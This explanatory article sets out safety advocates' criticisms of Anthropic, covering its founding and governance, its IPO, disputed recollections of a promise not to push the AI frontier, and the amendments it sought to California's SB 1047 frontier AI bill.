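# Safety advocates' case that Anthropic is too weak on regulation and too quick to race

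## Anthropic, its critics and the idea of regulatory capture

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of large language models. It is one of the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its main competitors are OpenAI and Google. Its leaders have warned for years that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and they present Anthropic as the company most careful to prevent one. Many people who share this worry no longer believe that claim. Safety advocates, who want stronger limits on advanced AI to prevent such a catastrophe, accuse Anthropic of softening safety laws, loosening its own commitments, speeding up the technology and refusing to call for a halt. Other critics object to the warnings themselves and accuse Anthropic of frightening governments into passing laws that suit it.

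### Founding and structure

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and because it did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

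Dario Amodei gave a fuller account of why the founders left OpenAI in early 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an onstage interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2019 and 2020 the future founders were studying scaling laws, which describe how a fairly simple algorithm improves at all kinds of cognitive tasks, at a predictable rate, when given more computation and data. They concluded that AI would soon matter enormously to the economy and to national security. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this forecast but did not seem to take seriously the care it called for. He has been more personal elsewhere. The Decoder, a news site, reported that he blamed a loss of trust in the leadership's sincerity rather than any technical disagreement, and Business Today (2026) quoted his question "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision".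 Daniela Amodei has described the departure more gently, saying the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). These are the founders' own accounts, and critics now accuse them of much the same insincerity about safety that they saw in OpenAI's leaders.

Anthropic's legal form is meant to address that suspicion. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty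 does not require directors to put safety first, so much depends on who chooses them.

Two groups share that power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the structure does much more to protect Anthropic's leaders from impatient investors than to protect the public from the leaders' mistakes.

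Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the end of the month, Nolan reported, the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion and it had more than 5,000 employees. Safety advocates doubt that a company with this much to lose will give up a lead for safety, and people who suspect it of rigging the rules can point to how much favourable rules would be worth to it.

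### The race to the top

Why would people who think AI might cause a catastrophe build it? Anthropic's answer has changed in emphasis since 2021 but keeps the same skeleton:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models, set norms that rivals copy, and help lawmakers write better rules.
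4. Work at the frontier is expensive, so the company has to succeed commercially as well.
5. A careful company should therefore build frontier AI and compete to sell it.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. It calls the company's decision to build frontier AI "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who are less so. It adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

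The bet depends on the claim that AI is coming anyway, which is awkward for Anthropic's founders because they did a lot to bring it about. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recalls that several of them worked out the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed how far sheer size could take a language model. Even so, in 2026 several well-funded companies in the United States and China are building frontier models and would carry on if Anthropic closed tomorrow. Anthropic's argument requires only that AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does. Critics who want governments to stop the whole field are denying a broader claim, that AI is coming regardless of what anyone does.

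The case for doing research at the frontier is more concrete. In 2023 Anthropic argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. It also expected that, if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce the convincing evidence needed. These reasons are plausible, but they support having access to frontier models, which doesn't require owning the company or leading the market. Anthropic has recently begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with employee-like access. No such arrangement was available in 2021, when a safety researcher who wanted access to a frontier model more or less had to work for a company that made one.

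The race to the top is Anthropic's theory that a successful, careful company pushes its competitors to adopt safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He describes a process that works mainly through hiring. When a sought-after researcher joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down exactly why. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He adds that customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

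His best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules linking the capability of its models to the safeguards they need. Anthropic was the first to release one, and he told the CFR audience that the other companies followed within a few months. That is real evidence that rivals will copy a document but much weaker evidence that they became safer, and it comes from the person with the most reason to believe they did. A company whose good habits spread to its rivals should also expect them to copy its retreats.

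Amodei concedes the main difficulty. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A better model from Anthropic gives its competitors a target and a reason to hurry. Anthropic anticipated this in 2023, when it wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, but that it would not let caution leave careful researchers stuck far behind the frontier. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Amodei allows that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Safety advocates could make more of that footnote than they have. If a close second place would give Anthropic much of the same influence while accelerating the field less, the company needs a further argument for being first, and nobody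 has measured how much better the race to the top works for the leader.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives an insider's account of Anthropic's reasoning. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before writing the letter. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually decided that it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems and each advance helps produce the next. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing as presenting RSI as the core business plan, and says the company claims there that it will lose to its rivals without RSI.

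Zarkesh's letter is forceful because it makes a point about motive while still treating the founders as sincere. Anthropic justifies its own speed by saying that it does not trust the others to lead. This gives it a continuing reason to think badly of them, because any evidence that OpenAI or Google has grown more careful weakens the case for Anthropic's racing. Zarkesh does not claim that the distrust is always mistaken, and credits Anthropic with setting precedents on transparency and making recent sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run. But people inside the company are badly placed to notice when the distrust is no longer warranted.

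### Who the critics are

Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from the AI safety community and, for most of its history, counted that community among its closest allies. In the months before the share sale, some prominent members of the community openly broke with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

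The safety critics agree about the danger but not the remedy. Some accept having a company at the frontier if it is in fact careful, but they want Anthropic to keep its promises and are angry that it made a pledge and later weakened it. Zarkesh is close to this position, as is the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' commitments.

A second group wants stronger laws. Its members expect competition to undermine any company's voluntary promises, so they care less about Anthropic's own policies than about which bills it backed, which it tried to change, and whether it tried to strengthen or weaken them. This group includes the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored a California bill on frontier AI in 2024.

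Halt advocates want frontier AI development stopped or paused. They include the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that was warning about advanced AI long before Anthropic existed. They object to Anthropic building the technology at all, even if it keeps its promises to do so carefully. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes "pacing", or slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up.

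People move between these positions, and some hold more than one. The Future of Life Institute, for example, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and it also lobbies for legislation. Still, the differences explain why Anthropic can seldom satisfy all its safety critics at once. If it supports a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans, a critic who complained about broken promises may be pleased to see a promise become a legal duty. But a campaigner for stricter law asks why the bill has no audits, and a halt advocate objects that companies can keep racing as long as they publish their plans.

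Accelerationists criticize Anthropic from the opposite side. They want AI built faster and with few rules, and many of them identify with a movement called e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism". They see Anthropic as a company that talks down the technology and invites government involvement. But they sometimes criticize Anthropic alongside safety advocates. Guillaume Verdon, one of the best-known figures in e/acc, who posts as Beff Jezos, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic in November 2026, as did the president of MIRI and the founder of PauseAI.

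### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a firm or industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

A firm can shape regulation to its advantage by making rules heavier or lighter. Heavier rules help when they cost competitors more. A safety audit that costs a few million dollars is negligible for a company worth a trillion but may bankrupt a start-up, so the large company can benefit even though it pays for the audit too. To make rules lighter, the firm can persuade legislators to drop a duty or narrow a definition, or it can ask for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Several American states now require AI companies to describe their safety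 practices in public, as Anthropic notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a mild federal statute with a preemption clause could override stricter state ones.

The popular charge against Anthropic is that it spreads fear about AI so that governments will impose heavier rules. Critics say the rules it asks for burden its rivals, especially small companies and those that release their models openly, more than they burden Anthropic.

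David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had made a similar charge that summer, claiming that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. In a statement printed by Fortune (2025), the company denied that he had ever said so and pointed out that he had argued for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. The denial addresses Huang's claim but not the charge of capture, because this kind of capture normally works through rules that bind everyone but hurt some far more than others.

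Criticism from safety advocates is harder to reconcile with the popular version of the regulatory capture claim. If Anthropic stirred up fear to get heavy regulation, the people who want the heaviest regulation should be its allies. Instead, they complain that it asks for too little and weakens what others propose. Anthropic also did not invent the fear. MIRI had been warning about AI for years before Anthropic existed, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, when he had no company of his own to protect.

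None of this clears Anthropic, because a shrewd company might want rules just heavy enough to trouble small competitors, and it would then draw complaints from both sides, as Anthropic does. Some safety critics also have their own theory of capture. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that the company "lobbied for self-serving regulation" while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. On one reading of that complaint, Anthropic uses its reputation to keep the rules light, which is nearly the reverse of what Sacks alleged. When a bill is under consideration, Anthropic should push for costly duties on its competitors if Sacks is right, but for amendments that lighten its own duties if it is using its reputation to protect itself.

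## Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier, 2021–2024

Safety advocates' oldest complaint about Anthropic is that it promised not to push the frontier of AI and then did. Investors, employees and well-wishers backed the company partly because they thought it would do its safety research close behind the leaders, without spurring them to go faster. Nobody has produced a document in which Anthropic promises this. The evidence is a product it held back, some carefully worded public statements, a leaked pitch to investors and the memories of people who spoke to Dario Amodei.

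### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company recounted a year later in *Core views on AI safety*. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, describes the start-up's roughly fifty people as in awe of what they had made. Amodei, the chief executive, knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune, Perrigo writes, but he held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public only in March 2023.

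Amodei has since explained the decision in a February 2026 podcast interview. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He also called the choice "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). It probably was, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first famous chatbot. This episode is the strongest support for people who thought the early Anthropic meant to hold back.

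In 2023, people debated whether the delay had slowed anybody down in the thread *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues. One participant guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude, though he gave this only about a 30% chance. Another answered that Anthropic deserved credit regardless, because a secret model speeds up the field less than one with a publicity campaign and paying customers, and because releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision. Both views could be right. But if the guess is right, delaying a launch is a weak form of restraint, since a strong model can alarm rivals as soon as they hear about it.

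### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

*Core views on AI safety* is the closest thing to a public promise. In it, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had started to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

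The first of these statements is about publishing research, and a company can keep its methods secret while selling the best model in the world. The remark about the gap is closer to what critics remember, because Anthropic was treating its position relative to other companies as a reason to release or withhold a model. But it was explaining a past decision, not setting a rule for future ones. Anthropic said it planned to make a different kind of commitment, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Those plans became the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains nothing about staying behind OpenAI.

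Amodei emphasised restraint more in interviews. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said Anthropic should not race ahead or try to build much bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel on his podcast that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, but had done a lot to stay on the frontier once it happened. A listener could fairly conclude that Anthropic meant to keep up without leading, though neither interview contained a legally enforceable promise.

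Anthropic told investors something different in a pitch deck for one of its funding rounds, which TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reported that the company planned to raise $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI, and to build a model called "Claude-Next" within 18 months for about a billion dollars. The model would be ten times more powerful than existing AI. Anthropic told investors that it had fully committed to commercialization in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

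The deck described Claude-Next as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", a phrase critics still quote. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites it as proof that Anthropic was building towards recursive self-improvement "all along". A sales phrase is weak evidence for that. TechCrunch connected it with constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, which falls short of an AI that designs its successor. But the critics do have a point, and they could have supported it with *Core views on AI safety*, where Anthropic listed constitutional AI among the first signs of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. So the company was advertising to investors a modest version of something it had just told the public could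 make the arrival of advanced AI "especially swift".

The prediction about an uncatchable lead is harder to explain away, and the LessWrong thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* contains most of the attempts. Anthropic might have meant a lead over newcomers, leaving it level with OpenAI. Or it might have planned to train the best models without selling them, so that any challenger would know it had improvements in reserve. One critic found both readings strained, because investors would be unlikely to give billions to a company that had promised never to outdo its main competitor. That objection seems right for ordinary finance but weaker for AI, where, as another participant pointed out, investors had already put enormous sums into a start-up that told them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation".

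### Claude 3 and the disputed assurance

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and said it could outperform GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with ‘near-human’ capabilities in some areas* (2024). The announcement described Claude 3 Opus, the largest version, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison (2024) called the scores "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release.

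Several people in the safety community thought they had been told that Anthropic would not push the frontier. The most important was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The essayist Gwern Branwen then said he had come away from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 believing that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but "only release access to second-best models", waiting for somebody else to raise the standard before it caught up. Mikhail Samin, a safety advocate who later wrote a long indictment of Anthropic's leadership, reported that Nishad Singh shared Moskovitz's recollection. Singh was a former executive of FTX, a crypto exchange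 that had also invested early in Anthropic.

Staff remembered it differently. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the Claude 3 thread that while he was deciding whether to join, he never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. He described its strategy at the time as "more amorphous", which meant thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Other employees told a forum writer that there had never been an explicit commitment, though staying back might have been a de facto priority a couple of years earlier. When asked directly, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out.

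Moskovitz's and Gwern's recollections deserve some suspicion because they emerged during a quarrel, and they are not fully independent, since Gwern spoke up after hearing what Moskovitz had said. But a participant in the 2023 thread reported, a year before Claude 3, that an Anthropic employee had recently told him the company wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, "but not at the actual front". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also quotes Anthropic staff member Zac Hatfield-Dodds as saying that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". This evidence is second-hand and informal, but it makes it hard to believe that Moskovitz and Gwern simply imagined things.

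They do not all remember the same promise, however, and whether Claude 3 broke it depends on the version. Gwern's is the strictest about products and the loosest about research, because it let Anthropic train whatever it liked as long as it sold only the second-best model. Under Moskovitz's, the answer depends on how one interprets "meaningfully". The employee quoted in 2023 was talking about capabilities themselves, so even an unreleased model could have broken that version.

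Claude 3 scored 50.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 35.7% for the original GPT-4, according to *Claude doesn't want to die*, a forum post from the week of the launch. But Anthropic had compared its model mainly with the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Claude 3 Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores, according to the opening post of the LessWrong thread. Anthropic acknowledged GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores in a footnote.

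Anthropic's defenders can say that Claude 3 trailed GPT-4 Turbo and so broke no promise, but then advertising it as "leading the frontier" was puffery. If the advertising was accurate, Anthropic broke at least Gwern's version of the promise. One critic in the thread thought the company had misled people either way. That judgment is slightly hasty, because a model can lead in some skills and lag in others, and some early users found Claude 3 better for programming than its scores suggested. But by Anthropic's own account, the model was noticeably ahead.

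Anthropic most likely did intend to hang back in 2022, described that intention warmly to people whose support it wanted, and let it lapse once ChatGPT had transformed the market. A company is entitled to change its plans, but the complaint about candour still stands. The belief that Anthropic would hang back gave people who wanted to work on safety without joining a race a reason to choose it over its rivals. If the company knew they believed this, it benefited from not correcting them. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which accepts that there was no "hard public commitment", still called it disappointing in June 2024 that Anthropic hadn't clarified its position. Only records from 2021 and 2022, such as Moskovitz's notes or Amodei's messages to early investors, could show whether Amodei made an actual promise.

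### Did founding Anthropic speed up the race?

A company might keep every promise it made and still make AI arrive sooner. Samin argues that Anthropic was supposed to build frontier models only to study them, but drifted into competing to sell them. Remmelt Ellen, another safety advocate, thinks the problem began before Anthropic existed. In a 2025 post, he called the founders "moderate accelerationists" and criticized them for scaling up language models at OpenAI and then starting a rival that competed on capabilities. He thinks each of these shortened the time to advanced AI so much that nothing else they did could make up for it.

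Ellen relies heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. In Hao's account, some researchers at OpenAI wanted to scale up gradually, while Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once. The team published its scaling laws and results, so competitors knew what to pursue. Other companies were slower to scale up. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese companies also held off. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

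This is a serious argument about GPT-3, but it does much less to show that founding Anthropic made things worse, because nearly all of the evidence comes from before 2021. If Amodei's circle was as important to OpenAI's progress as Ellen says, its departure should have slowed OpenAI down. Ellen could reply that the methods were public by then and OpenAI no longer needed the people who had developed them. OpenAI did go on to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 without them. But if the race could continue without these researchers at OpenAI in 2022, it could probably have continued without them at Anthropic too.

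If Anthropic had never existed, the other companies would probably have done much the same until March 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT when no Claude was on sale, and ChatGPT alarmed Google. The main exception is the rumoured demonstration of Claude, which would matter a great deal if it prompted ChatGPT's launch. The case against Anthropic is stronger after Claude 3, because OpenAI now had a competitor that claimed to be ahead of it. *Claude doesn't want to die* suggests that the marketing may have intensified the race more than the modest gain in capability did. If so, Anthropic could have done less harm by releasing the same model with a duller announcement.

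Some people thought the competition was a good thing. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post from April 2024, argues from an investor's point of view. If OpenAI alone has the best version of a world-changing technology, it can charge what it likes and will attract heavy investment. If several companies have comparable products, they split the investment and can all expect lower profits. But Anthropic's record share sale does not suggest that competition has deterred investors. A monopolist might have raised even more, though nobody has offered evidence of that.

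Rivalry also affects how a company divides its money. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* raises the concern that OpenAI, with a smaller lead, might spend less on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But it also says that having Anthropic at the frontier has improved OpenAI's alignment research and safety commitments. Both effects are plausible and could easily be happening at once.

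Release dates alone cannot show whether Claude sped up its rivals, because chips, money and research methods were all changing at the same time, but internal records might. Ellen's case would be much stronger if planning documents from OpenAI or Google showed managers bringing a launch forward, cutting a round of safety tests or asking for a bigger training run because of Claude. Evidence that schedules were fixed long before and left unchanged would make Anthropic's case much stronger. Investors could also say where their money would otherwise have gone. Without such records, both "a few years" and "no difference" are guesses.

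Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, thinks critics are wrong to suggest that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. But he accepts that their objection is fair if his choice is treated as a policy, since other investors worried about AI were reasoning the same way. The technology would arrive without any one of these investors, but together they fund a good deal of its development.

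Anthropic replies that safety research needs frontier models. Even if it does, Anthropic could have trained and studied them while selling only its second-best model, which is what Gwern thought it had agreed to do. To defend releasing its best model, the company has to cite its need for revenue.

A critic in the 2023 thread challenged the research argument. Language models could barely add three-digit numbers until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy from near zero to about 80%, and Amodei had admitted that he did not know why. The critic argued that if researchers need larger models because they can't predict what those models will do, they should stop scaling until they understand what happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4. An Anthropic researcher in the same thread agreed that even a one-in-three chance of alignment proving practically impossible would be "absolutely terrifying",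 and that nobody should create a system that might be catastrophic without compelling evidence that it won't be. By that standard the critic's proposal is reasonable, and there was plenty left to learn from the models of 2023. Its weakness is that OpenAI and Google would have kept scaling, and Anthropic's researchers would have been unable to study the models that came next.

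## California's SB 1047: the amendments Anthropic asked for

Anthropic often defends its speed by saying that its rivals would carry on without it, but a law could bind those rivals too. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced such a bill in California, Senate Bill 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. Safety advocates thought of the bill as largely their own. The blog Astral Codex Ten traces part of the bill's origin to an acquaintance of the blogger who explained AI risk to a state senator. Anthropic agreed with the bill's aims but declined to support it unless the legislature amended it.

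### The bill before the amendments

Anthropic was responding to the July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. It also applied to anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, meaning to train it further on additional data. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

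The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that an AI system commits with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and switching off the model and every derivative the developer controlled. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and managing its risks. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to specify the tests and the results required, with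 enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance and standards, review companies' yearly certificates of compliance, and set the computing threshold from 2027. A senior officer would have to sign each certificate under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year.

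The attorney general could sue over any breach of these duties, even if it had hurt no one. From 2026 the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, that meant up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. But a court could issue an injunction ordering a company to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

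### What Anthropic asked for

In a "support if amended" letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. It wrote that catastrophic risks were likely in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", namely that companies should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have some incentive to make it work. It would not support the existing text, but promised support if the legislature made all the changes it asked for. If only some were made, it said it "may or may not" support the bill.

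Anthropic's main request was to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Each company would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. If a catastrophe occurred and a defect in the protocol had materially contributed, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But an AI system can in principle learn to refuse, so Anthropic said its developer has a greater duty to the public. The state could still act before harm occurred if a company failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, if it lied about the protocol, or if a catastrophe was imminent.

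Anthropic reasoned that the state would not need the Frontier Model Division if it no longer judged the content of protocols. It also criticized the division for having a vague mandate and no experience building frontier models. Anthropic proposed letting the existing Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models, which would reduce the number of models the law covered. The agency could not lower the threshold to cover more.

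Anthropic also wanted to delete a requirement that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices, which it said had nothing to do with catastrophes. It wanted to delete identity checks on customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, because federal rules already required them. Both deletions could be good policy, but Anthropic sells access to its models, so it also had a commercial reason to oppose uniform prices.

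The request about whistleblowers is harder to defend. The July bill protected employees who reported a dangerous model even if their employer was obeying the law. Anthropic wanted to limit the bill's protection to reports of false statements about the protocol or failures to follow it, arguing that broader wording might encourage "spurious" complaints that leaked trade secrets. It said it did not mean to reduce the protections already in California's labour code. But under Anthropic's plan the state could not object to a weak protocol. An employee might therefore be the only person able to warn that a company was following a bad one, and the bill would no longer have protected that employee.

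Most of the smaller requests came from practical experience. Anthropic said it had found many ambiguities in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, then less than a year old, when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It therefore wanted less exact requirements for testing, and pointed out that a company could hardly describe every test before a training run lasting several months. It also found an apparent drafting mistake that might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. It said a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract the people dealing with the incident.

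The table compares the July text with each of Anthropic's requests and with the bill the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

| July text | Anthropic's request | Final text | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for any violation; injunctions only after harm or under imminent threat | Act before harm only over a missing or ignored protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Large fines on developers only after harm or under imminent threat; injunctions without that condition | Weaker on fines, stronger on injunctions |
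| Protocol must give "reasonable assurance" | Make its quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with protocol quality among four factors | Clarified, perhaps slightly weaker |
| New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it; let an existing agency raise the threshold | No division; existing agency sets thresholds, guidance and binding audit rules, subject to a board's approval | Weaker overall, stronger on audits |
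| Uniform public prices | Delete | Deleted | Weaker, but not on safety |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Delete | Kept | Little change |
| Protection for staff who report violations or dangerous models | Limit it to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Kept | Little change |
| Contractors must run their own reporting systems | Remove duties on contractors | Contractors' staff may use the developer's system | Clarified |
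| Specific, repeatable tests named before training | Demand less precision | General procedure before training; repeatable record of tests before release | Clarified, slightly weaker |
| Assessment before any use of a model | Allow outside testing first | Exemption for training and evaluation | Clarified |
| Certificate under penalty of perjury | Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Signed statement of compliance | Weaker |
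| Catch-all for other grave harms | Remove it; exempt national security operations | Catch-all kept; exemption for conflicts with federal contracts | Slightly weaker |
| Protocol goes to the new division | Publish a redacted copy instead | Redacted protocols and audit reports public; attorney general can demand full copies | Stronger |
| Fine-tuning counts from 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Count it only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | It must also cost more than $10 million | Clarified, weaker for small projects |
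| Courts may order deletion of a model | Replace deletion with highly secure storage | No mention of deletion | Slightly weaker |
| 72 hours to report incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Unchanged |

Anthropic got five of these fifteen changes more or less outright, a compromise on seven and nothing on three. In one case, the final bill went further in limiting enforcement than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's July plan let the state act against a company that lied about its protocol, even if the lie had hurt nobody. Under the final bill, the attorney general could seek an injunction against that company, but the large fine required harm or an imminent threat. The legislature also moved the first annual audits from 2028 to 2026, which Anthropic hadn't asked for.

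Anthropic asked for lighter rules, and its changes to fine-tuning and the computing threshold would have helped smaller companies, so these requests do not fit the popular version of the regulatory capture charge. They fit the safety advocates' version better, since most of the changes also reduced Anthropic's own duties. They are just as consistent with a sincere belief that the bill would work badly.

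### Wiener, the sponsors and the letter to Newsom

Wiener, the bill's author, told Zeff (2024) that "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments" and that he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Zeff's article was nonetheless titled *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm also defended the amendments. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin wrote that limiting fines to cases of harm or imminent risk narrowed liability "in a manner that still protects public safety". He said the new wording on injunctions brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court can grant one only if a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. He also said "reasonable care" was the most common standard in civil liability law, so courts would know how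 to apply it. Wiener and Calvin were trying to get the bill through its final votes and had every reason to play down their concessions. Still, they knew the text better than most of the people who accused Anthropic of wrecking it, and they evidently thought the amended bill was worth passing.

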